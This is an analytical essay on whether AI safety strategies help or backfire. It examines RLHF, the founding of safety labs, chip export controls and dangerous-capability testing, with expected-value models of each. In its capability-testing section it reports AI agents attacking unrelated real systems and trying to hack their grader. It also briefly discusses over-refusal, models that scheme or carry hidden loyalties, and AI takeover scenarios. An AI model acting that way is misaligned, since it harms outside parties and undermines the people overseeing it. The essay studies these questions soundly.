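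Other research has found clearer sign reversals. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, which found that training a model to give the same answer however someone phrases the question can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. One of the human proposals cites a 2024 experiment by Razin and colleagues in which training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers cut the share of requests that a model refused from 74.4% to 33.4%. This kind of training rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further, and a third answer that nobody wanted can then become more likely.

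These cases show that safety measures can worsen the behaviour they target, but they don't show how often. Researchers publish striking reversals and may not write up minor ones. They can also discard a bad training method the same day, so a high harm rate among first attempts would do little damage.

### From a proxy to the long-run effect

All these experiments measured a proxy, an early result that stands in for the one researchers care about. A proxy can mislead. If the trial of antiarrhythmic drugs had measured only heartbeats, and not deaths, a deadly treatment could have looked like a success.

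| Experiment | What researchers measured | What a strategist wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for developers | Time to finish a task | Whether faster software development makes AI safer or more dangerous |
| Headlines about catastrophe | Concern reported in a survey | Which harms governments will act on |
| Choosing between research ideas | Scores on benchmarks | Which research will reduce the risk from powerful AI |
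| Automated safety research | Behaviour of existing models in tests | Whether cheaper safety training will prevent harm or encourage companies to release dangerous systems sooner |

A short calculation shows how much information is lost between the proxy and the long-run effect. Let *a* be the probability that a decision improves the proxy, and *q* the probability that the long-run effect has the same sign as the effect on the proxy. If we leave out null results and assume that *q* is the same for good and bad effects on the proxy, the probability of a long-run benefit is

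*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose an experiment raises *a* from 70% to 95%, and the signs match 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6). The probability of a long-run benefit then rises only from 54% to 59%. In general, this probability changes by 2*q* − 1 times the change in *a*. The multiplier is 0.2 here and would be 0.8 if the signs matched 90% of the time. If they matched half the time, it would be zero, and even a perfect experiment would provide no information about the long run.

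Researchers can estimate *q* for heart drugs by running trials that measure both heartbeats and deaths, but for AI strategy they have to use judgment because nobody has observed the long-run outcomes. It is probably higher for safety training than for the speed of software development. A model that lies less in tests is likely to be at least somewhat safer in use, while faster programming helps both safety researchers and their less careful competitors.

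Even in safety training, a higher score may not mean a better model. In the run with 340 versions, the one with the highest safety score (48, compared with 22 for the eventual winner) was also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers rejected it because they had decided beforehand to check for this. But they tested general abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and they acknowledge that their methods may have damaged others. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

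### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

If experiments can test only proxies, governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding too much evidence can delay urgent action. A high standard favours risks that are easy to measure or have already caused harm over those that are hard to study. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to put off regulation.

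They propose that early rules should help produce the missing evidence. For example, a government could require developers to assess the risks of their models and report serious incidents. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, so a government that waits for evidence without requiring them to share it could wait indefinitely.

One argument for waiting is that a rule is also an untested intervention and can backfire. AI changes quickly, so a rule may target a problem that no longer exists by the time it takes effect. If a government had based a rule on METR's 2025 trial, the finding might have been out of date within a year. Rules can also be hard to repeal, and the cost of complying falls most heavily on small companies. An article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, sums up this position in its title, "Base AI policy on evidence,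 not existential angst".

The earlier expected-value formula can show what the two sides disagree about. Acting now is worth *pG* − *hL*, where *p* and *h* are the chances of benefit and harm, and *G* and *L* are their sizes. Suppose that a government instead waits for evidence, and introduces the rule only if the evidence shows that it helps. Let *e* be the probability that such evidence ever arrives, and *d* the share of the benefit lost through the delay. Waiting is then worth *ep*(1 − *d*)*G*, so it is better than acting now when

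*ep*(1 − *d*)*G* > *pG* − *hL*.

Suppose a rule has a 50% chance of a benefit of size *G* and a 10% chance of an equally large harm, and waiting for evidence loses a tenth of the benefit. Acting now is worth 0.4*G*. Waiting is worth 0.45*G* if the evidence is certain to arrive, but only 0.225*G* if there is a 50% chance of it. Waiting is better only if the evidence is at least 89% likely to arrive. If the harm is three times the benefit, that threshold falls to 44%.

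People therefore have reason to wait if they expect evidence to arrive anyway or think a bad rule would do great damage, and reason to act if they think companies will keep the evidence to themselves or that a delay could be disastrous. The example assumes that a government can't withdraw a rule that turns out to be harmful. If it could, acting early would be less risky.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that policy should rest on evidence, but it counts predictions with a sound basis in technical methods or historical experience as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after he vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. The report recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside experts evaluate their models,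 that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that governments collect reports of incidents.

In the formula, such rules raise *e* and probably keep *L* small, because a reporting requirement is less likely to do serious damage than a ban. But they could still do more harm than good, for example if a company stopped looking for dangers that it would have to disclose.

A government could test for this by randomly choosing which developers must start reporting first and comparing them with the rest. But only a few companies build the most powerful models, so the comparison could detect only a very large effect. It would also measure only changes in reporting and testing over the first few years, which are again a proxy for the long-run risk.

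## What hindsight shows about past AI strategy decisions

The decisions to pursue human-feedback research, found safety-focused laboratories, control chip exports and test for dangerous capabilities have each had years to produce results. Supporters and critics of these decisions agree on much of what happened but, as with the sanctions on Rhodesia, disagree about what would have happened without them.

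### Training models from human feedback

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training steers the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Christiano expected this work to help. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he writes that the simplest plausible ways of making AI do what people want rely on human judgments of its behaviour, but that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such judgments too expensive to train on. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could move on to its harder problems, such as judging actions whose consequences are difficult to evaluate.

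The method worked, though later than he had planned. He had meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, a schedule that was about two and a half times too optimistic. He also expected more advanced methods, in which AI systems help people judge, to give interesting results with medium-sized language models, but he was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with human feedback and quickly became the most successful AI product until then.

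Christiano still thinks the research did more good than harm. It fixed basic problems that are common in models without such training, and it gave researchers realistic failures to study. Critics worry that it also hides problems, because a model trained to avoid answers that look bad may still give bad answers that look fine. He replies that without human feedback, developers would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes.

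The main criticism of the research is that it sped up AI. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where it appeared, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He also thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

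| Who | What the estimate covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI on human feedback and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared assumptions. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size. Habryka's estimate in weeks is higher because he thinks the $10 billion went more directly into building general AI, and because he allows for a small chance that ChatGPT made the race between companies much worse.

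Both therefore think that ChatGPT brought powerful AI closer, which left less time to prepare. Suppose that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points (an invented figure). Losing four weeks would then raise the chance by about 0.4 points, and losing sixteen would raise it by about 1.5. The research helped overall if it lowered the risk by more than this in other ways, but nobody has measured whether it did. Christiano would probably estimate a smaller increase from the lost time, since few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018 and he expects most useful safety work to happen once systems are closer to being dangerous.

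He also argues that others would have developed the method sooner or later. His example is John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT. He thinks Schulman would have done something equally good without him. Habryka answers that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that the work would speed up commercial AI. Habryka adds that people had defended the research to him partly by saying it might not have happened without them.

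That defence and Christiano's pull in opposite directions. Let *B* be the reduction in risk from the research and *C* the increase in risk from the speed-up, and let *x* and *y* be the shares of each that would have happened anyway. The net effect of doing the research is

(1 − *x*)*B* − (1 − *y*)*C*.

If *x* and *y* are equal, the net effect gets smaller as they rise, but its sign never changes. The argument that others would have done it anyway can change the assessment of a decision from harmful to helpful only if *y* is larger than *x*, meaning that others would have supplied more of the commercial product than of the safety knowledge.

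Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney and released in early 2023, as a possible comparison. He called it economically unviable because it behaved so erratically, and he took this as a sign that nothing else could replace human feedback. But he relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and users could also manipulate the chatbot by planting text in its search results.

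Better evidence on the speed-up would come from laboratories without ties to OpenAI's safety researchers. If one of them was already developing training with human feedback by 2022, the speed-up was small. Whether the research did more good than harm also depends on whether methods that build on human feedback can control much more powerful systems. Christiano concedes that if the whole approach is impractical, most of the benefits he claims aren't real.

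### Founding safety-focused laboratories

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI safely, openly and for everyone's benefit. DT Next's *OPENAI case* describes how it changed. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary in which investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft eventually put in more than $13 billion. In 2020 OpenAI kept the inner workings of GPT-3 secret. In late 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days and the board was replaced.

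Musk sued, accusing Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's original mission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found unanimously that he had filed too late. It never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Even a ruling on that would not have shown whether OpenAI had made AI safer or more dangerous, because a laboratory can do either whether or not it keeps its founding promises.

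For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and heard both favorable and critical views of OpenAI. Jamie Bernardi thought its existence might be good overall, because releasing models widely gave the world experience with AI and drew policymakers' attention. Daniel Filan compared OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the three biggest oil companies, saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded those companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

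Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they expected the company's existence to lower the overall risk from AI. They expected other companies to copy its published safety methods and match its good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

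Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is now winning the race its chief executive warns about and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic influences its rivals, but thinks it pulls them towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. He believes even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, and if so, the gain in safety doesn't make up for the faster race. He also sees a weakness in the argument about hiring. Applicants may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

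Rivals have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could explain this without any influence from Anthropic. The clearest recent example has the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. This order fits a race to the top, but both promises came two months after a serious incident at OpenAI that gave every company a reason to invite inspectors. Mowshowitz adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

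Judging Anthropic also depends on what its founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or they might have strengthened the company that was already strongest. Anthropic could also have stayed behind the frontier, since Amodei says a race to the top works to some extent from second place. The founders first decided to start a safety-focused company and later decided to lead the field, and one of these decisions may have done good and the other harm.

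Internal records could narrow the disagreement. If they showed that Anthropic caused rivals to release models earlier, and that rivals adopted safety practices only when laws required them, the case that Anthropic did harm would be much stronger. Records showing the reverse would support Amodei. Lawsuits may produce some of this evidence, since the Musk trial gave outsiders a rare look inside OpenAI. Judging the overall effect would still require weighing months of lost time against better safeguards.

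### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Supporters expected this to slow Chinese AI development and help democracies stay ahead. Amodei is one of these supporters. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that he named the controls alongside safety research and transparency rules in an essay on how to avoid disaster.

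This expectation assumes that the controls will lengthen the American lead and that a longer lead will reduce the risk. Holden Karnofsky defended the second assumption in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that a country far ahead can propose a deal to slow down without fearing that a rival who cheats will immediately overtake it. If the two countries are level, cheating could win the race. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, worried that a government might use its lead to try to crush China, which he thought would make a preemptive war substantially more likely. Karnofsky said he wouldn't support a lead for that purpose.

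What happened after 2022 doesn't settle the first step. The American company Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained a competitive model on about 2,000 of them. Supporters can say that DeepSeek would have done more with better chips, while critics can say that it learned to use chips more efficiently because they were scarce. The American government closed the gap in the rules that allowed those slower chips in October 2023, and by late 2026 Amodei was asking Congress to pass three more bills on the subject. Mowshowitz supports the bills but thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei believes. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, so we can't tell from the size of the lead how much of it came from the controls.

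There is a little evidence on the second step. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the controls had not ruled out cooperation. The two governments might have agreed on more without the controls, or China might have been less willing to talk if it had not been behind in AI.

Knowing exactly how much the controls lengthen the lead would not be enough to tell whether they do more good than harm. Suppose they lengthen it by twelve months and raise the chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe by two percentage points. If American companies spend three of those months on extra safety work, the benefit is 1.25 points at the earlier invented value of five points per year, and the controls do more harm than good. If the companies spend all twelve months on it, the benefit is five points and the controls do more good than harm.

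Records from Chinese laboratories could settle the first step by showing which models they delayed or abandoned for lack of chips. The second step requires evidence that American developers used their lead to slow down, and that the controls brought neither government closer to war. Amodei argues that the lead is large enough to let American companies take precautions. Whether they do is easier to observe than how close the two governments came to war.

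### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Developers test new models for dangerous skills, such as hacking, so they can add safeguards or delay a release. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that tests of a model's outward behaviour could get researchers up to 85% of the way to what they need.

In 2026 some of these tests caused harm themselves. In July, a large group of AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked real computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt, that the economic damage was minimal, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

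OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The favourable reading is that the tests revealed a dangerous tendency while the agents were still too weak to do great damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same tendency could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The incident was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The other was AI's growing role in building its successors. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak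 for researchers to learn much about such dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

On the unfavourable reading, the testers created the danger by telling agents to hack and giving them the means. Outside organisations then suffered attacks that ordinary use might never have caused. A comment on *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* draws a parallel with security software, which needs extensive access to the systems it protects and has often given attackers a new way in.

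The major companies already test their models before release, but Mowshowitz sees little to make them act on a bad result. The pauses show that companies will change their plans after a serious enough scare, but an accident during a test prompted those pauses, not a model's test score.

The missing comparison is how the same agents would have behaved without the hacking test. Researchers could partly find out by giving them ordinary work, such as fixing software, inside a sealed imitation of the internet. No such experiment is possible for the other three decisions. If the agents attacked unrelated systems during ordinary work too, the July test revealed a danger that customers would otherwise have been the first to encounter. If they did so only when assigned to hack, the test largely produced the behaviour it found. The decision's long-run benefit or harm would still depend on whether developers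 used the time gained from the pauses to make later models safer.

### What people in the field estimate

Practitioners who know these cases well disagree about whether AI safety work has done more good than harm. McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and five said the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Adam Gleave went further and said that the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". McLean warns that the other twelve didn't necessarily disagree, because he didn't raise every topic with everyone. He had also chosen people who took the risk from AI seriously, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group that several of the experts criticised.

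The 2026 post *A brief list* tentatively puts the odds that the work has been net positive at 60%. It names several possible harms besides great-power conflict and faster AI progress. Bad regulation could make things worse, activism could turn people against the cause, and misleading research could give false reassurance. Preventing an AI takeover could make a human takeover more likely, which might be worse. Controlling AI systems could make them hostile, or could wrong them if they have moral status. And as the field grows, its members may become less honest and less careful in their thinking.

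The author left out several other worries as implausible or out of date. One was that safety efforts mainly slow down the most careful developers, which seemed less convincing once Anthropic took the lead. Every worry on the main list had been known for several years, so the list may be nearly complete, but the author suspects there are more to find. A reader commented that known considerations may also change in importance as the technology changes.

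Much of the doubt behind Karnofsky's "50+ε%" comes from judging effects over billions of years. He says that giving out bed nets against malaria would also come very close to 50/50 on that scale. Wiblin suggested 60/40 for technical work on safety and security, but he was thinking of how people will look back in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky found those odds more reasonable for smaller aims.

The meaning of 60/40 also changed during the conversation. Wiblin first described it as a 60% chance of a positive effect and a 40% chance of a "neutral or harmful" one. Later he said that most work probably makes no difference, and applied the odds only to work that does. If 90% of projects make no difference, then under the second definition 6% help and 4% do harm, and with equal stakes the expected gain is 0.02*G*. Under the first definition, at most 40% do harm, so the expected gain is at least 0.2*G*,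 or ten times as much.

Wiblin also asked whether doubling all the work on AI safety could really have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky thought the chance would be higher, because individual errors partly cancel out in a large group. His reasoning can be put into a simple model. Suppose that each of *n* projects has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two projects. The chance that the total effect is positive is then roughly

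Φ(0.02*n* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

| Number of projects | Independent projects (*ρ* = 0) | Slightly correlated projects (*ρ* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 58% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 58% |

If the projects are independent, a large field is almost certain to help even though each project is close to a coin toss. But a correlation of 0.01 between projects keeps the chance that the field helps below 58%, however many projects there are. AI safety projects often depend on the same assumptions, such as that more time before powerful AI arrives is valuable, and if one of these is wrong, many projects fail together. Karnofsky expected some projects to offset one another, which would raise the chance.

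All these figures are opinions about whether projects helped or did harm, not counts of projects that did either. Checking them against a count would require about 200 independent decisions with known outcomes to distinguish a true rate of 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence, and about 20,000 to distinguish 51% from 50%.

The people giving estimates also don't represent everyone who has considered the question. Someone who concludes that the work does harm, or that nobody can tell whether it helps or harms, has a reason to leave. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, in 2025 for reasons of this kind. Those who remain are more likely to believe that their work helps, and some have a financial interest in the answer. Karnofsky and Amodei both work for Anthropic, though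 Karnofsky's estimate does not flatter the company.

### Why four cases don't give a rate

Nobody knows how many of these four decisions did harm, so the harm rate among them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as it could for any untested decisions.

Suppose internal records and new experiments eventually showed that exactly one of the four decisions had done harm. The observed rate would be 25%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 81%. The interval also assumes that the four are a random sample of AI strategy decisions. They are among the most famous, largely because they had big effects and people disagreed about them. A research grant that helped or did nothing without attracting attention would not have been on the list.

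The cases are not independent either. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to start directly with human feedback instead of an artificial substitute. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which trains and tests its own models, and he campaigns for export controls. If human-feedback research did harm by making ChatGPT possible, it did so through OpenAI, which was itself founded for safety, so the same weeks of lost time would count against both the research and the founding of the lab. The number of cases is also partly a choice, since founding OpenAI and founding Anthropic could count as two decisions, as could the export controls of 2022 and 2023.

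## Reasons the rate for AI could be higher or lower

The four past decisions don't supply a harm rate, so people who think AI's rate differs from medicine's have to argue from how AI decisions work. Some point to long chains of cause and effect or to rivals who react. Others point to how badly AI development may go if nobody tries to change it. Putting numbers into these arguments shows how far each could move the rate. Calculations without a named source are original to this reference and use illustrative inputs.

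### Long causal chains

An AI strategy decision usually affects the long-run outcome through several steps, and a step can turn a benefit into a harm. In remarks reprinted in *Quotes*, a collection about how AI safety work can backfire, Karnofsky gives the example of research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against people. A new detection method may draw developers away from another approach that would have worked, or it may work but lead them to think the problem is more fully solved than it is. Wiblin, his interviewer, added that people who can reliably direct an AI could use it to seize power.

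Suppose an effect passes through *n* links, and each link independently reverses it with probability *q*. As on Bostrom's deliberation ladder, two reversals cancel out, so the final effect has the wrong sign when their number is odd. The probability of that is

(1 − (1 − 2*q*)^*n*)/2.

| Links | Each reverses 5% of the time | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 32% |
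| 5 | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 10 | 33% | 45% | 50% |

Someone who is right about each link in a ten-link chain 90% of the time will be right about the direction of the overall effect only slightly more than half the time. But the chance of a reversal never goes above 50% as long as each link is more likely to preserve the effect than to reverse it. A long chain can therefore remove most of the reason to expect a benefit without giving any reason to expect harm.

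The links are probably not independent either, because how well a strategist understands the AI industry affects how likely they are to be right about each one. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, so that it still averages 10%. The risk of a reversal then falls from 34% to 27% for five links, and from 45% to 33% for ten.

Checking the links along the way helps more. Suppose the strategist can observe the first three of five links and stops as soon as one goes wrong. She then abandons the plan 27% of the time, and the chance of harm drops to 13% because only two links remain unchecked. This works only if she can observe the early links and if stopping undoes what has happened so far.

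Many decisions also have some direct benefit. A company that fixes a security flaw protects its models this year, whatever the outcome of a longer chain of effects. If the direct benefit is larger than the worst harm the chain could cause, the total effect is positive no matter how many links reverse.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a problem that arises when any member of a group can act for everyone. The person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefit, even if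 everybody means well and nobody's judgment is biased.

In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*, and each of *N* actors estimates it with an independent random error. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. The probability that at least one does is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor goes ahead only if her error is larger than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

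The harm rate depends on how many good and bad initiatives there are to begin with. It differs from that 58% because a larger group is also more likely to carry out good initiatives. Bostrom and his colleagues at one point assume that values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half of all possible initiatives are harmful. Under that assumption, the share of carried-out initiatives that are harmful is as follows.

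| Actors who could go ahead | Chance that someone carries out an initiative worth −1 | Share of initiatives carried out that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 29% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 40% |
| 20 | 97% | 48% |

With twenty actors, an initiative goes ahead if it looks good to any one of them. Almost every idea meets that condition, so the harm rate is close to the 50% that would result from carrying out every idea.

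Founding an AI laboratory fits the unilateralist's curse fairly well, since one group with money and talent can do it even if everyone else decides against it. Publishing a training method fits even better, as it needs only one author. Export controls are closer to a second version of the curse, in which any member of a group can spoil an initiative. If several countries make a product, any one of them can defeat the controls by selling it. The curse may therefore lead to too many laboratories and too few lasting joint restrictions.

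The curse is stronger when the actors' errors are more independent. People who consider founding a safety-focused laboratory have often read the same arguments and may make the same mistakes. If all five actors made the same error, the chance of a harmful initiative going ahead would stay at 16%.

Actors can also correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an actor should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. If all four follow this rule, the harmful share falls from 38% to about 20%, which is lower than for a lone actor who uses no threshold. However, they also miss some good initiatives. Actors who can communicate may do better still by sharing their evidence or holding a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety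 rules at a conference the following year.

Bostrom and his colleagues also acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted against the views of their contemporaries, so a rule of deferring to the group might have done more harm than good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, so a push towards acting alone brought them closer to the right level of deference. Founders of technology companies today are not known for deferring to authority, so the second reply is a reason to take the curse more seriously for AI than for science before the Enlightenment.

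### Risks that trade off against each other

Karnofsky worries about AI systems taking over the world and about "the wrong humans taking over the world". He thinks many measures that reduce one risk increase the other. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, explained part of the reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. If only two companies build the most powerful AI, it is easier for them to agree on precautions, and for a government to regulate them, than if ten do. But if the two succeed, a very small number of people control an extremely powerful technology, which Toner thinks has usually ended badly.

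AI could make such control unusually complete. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, many people believe leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. These systems could replace human workers, and most people would lose economic and political power as a result. A few people could then choose the goals of the systems that run the economy, the government and the military.

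Whether a measure helps or harms can depend on the sizes of the risks it affects. Suppose a licensing rule cuts the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but raises the risk of extreme power concentration by a fifth. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally bad and that extreme power concentration has a 10% chance of happening. The rule then reduces the combined risk only if the chance of losing control is above 10%. Wiblin said in the interview with Toner that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. The rule would lower the combined risk by eight percentage points if the chance is 1 in 2, but raise it by about two points if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

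This affects the harm rate for the whole field, because people are pushing in both directions. If half of all projects make AI development more centralised and half make it less so, then half push the wrong way, whichever way is right. Karnofsky believes most policy work shifts this balance to some extent. He adds that giving a government more options is not neutral, since nobody knows who will be in power when it uses them. But most projects also have other effects, so the 50% harm rate applies only where the effect on centralisation outweighs the rest.

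Toner and Wiblin suggest looking for measures that reduce one or both risks without increasing either. Toner suggests requiring AI companies to disclose more, hiring more technical experts into government, and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Wiblin gives the example of research on finding hidden goals in AI models, which could expose both goals that arose by accident during training and secret loyalties that someone inserted to prepare a power grab. He thinks most technical research helps with at least one risk and worsens neither. Karnofsky is less sure that technical work avoids the trade-off, because policymakers will react to what alignment research finds.

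### When others respond

Companies and governments change their plans in response to other people's actions, and this can reverse the effect an action was meant to have. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen with a minimum safety standard. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, adapts and sells it. Each can pay to improve safety and performance, and they share the revenue. The developer moves first and anticipates what the specialist will do.

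In their main example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Each extra unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The product is already safer than that, so the rule seems harmless. The following steps are this reference's own arithmetic from the paper's figures:

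1. Without the rule, the developer's share of the revenue from safety is 0.25. After its cost of 0.0625, it keeps 0.1875.
2. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.4 even if the developer adds nothing. The developer would then receive half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost.
3. Since 0.2 is more than 0.1875, the developer stops paying for safety.
4. The specialist raises safety to 0.4, as the law requires, and goes no further. The rule has made the product a fifth less safe.

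Floors below 0.375 have no effect in this example, because the developer would lose money by adding nothing. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, and higher ones increase it. If a government picked a floor between 0 and 1 at random, the floor would reduce safety 12.5% of the time, increase it 50% of the time, and otherwise change nothing. The average loss would be about 0.06, compared with an average gain of 0.25.

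Governments don't pick floors at random, though. Companies have reason to lobby for standards that their products already meet, and all the harmful floors in this model are at or below that level. Political compromise could therefore make the true harm rate for such rules much higher than 12.5%.

Better-placed rules avoid the problem. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, safety doubles. Each company's profit from safety also rises, from 0.1875 to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues found that rules for the developer alone never backfire in their model. They also proved that, in a wide range of similar games, at least one possible rule for specialists backfires. These results are mathematical, assume two companies that maximise profit, and use no data on real regulation, so they show how a safety rule can do harm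 but not how often one does.

Safety research could provoke a similar response. *Quotes* includes Wei Dai's argument that solving problems obvious to company leaders may be useless or harmful. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve problems they don't notice. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem. If the release moves from five years away to four, the chance the problem is still unsolved at release rises from 59% to 66%.

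That harm arises only if leaders would otherwise have waited. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that too many of the companies building AI don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down. If he is right, they may release the AI even with the visible problem unsolved, so solving it would remove a danger without bringing the release forward. The same work could therefore do good in a reckless industry even if it would do harm in a cautious one.

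Strategists can sometimes predict how others will respond to a decision. To judge an export control, Toner asks what the other country will do instead. A ban on selling it light bulbs would be pointless, because it could buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and a new competitor would struggle to replace it. She therefore thinks the case for controlling chip-making equipment is much simpler than the case for controlling chips. Her organisation's research contributed to the equipment controls, so she isn't a neutral judge of them, but her test relies only on facts about suppliers, which outsiders can check.

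### How bad the default outcome is

A disturbance is more likely to do harm if things were going well before it. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg base a rule of thumb for biological enhancement on this point. They suggest asking why evolution hasn't already made a change to the body before making it ourselves. Natural selection has tuned the body for a very long time, so most random alterations make it work worse. They allow for exceptions, such as when living conditions have changed or when people want something that evolution doesn't favour. A strong appetite, for instance, was more useful when food was scarce.

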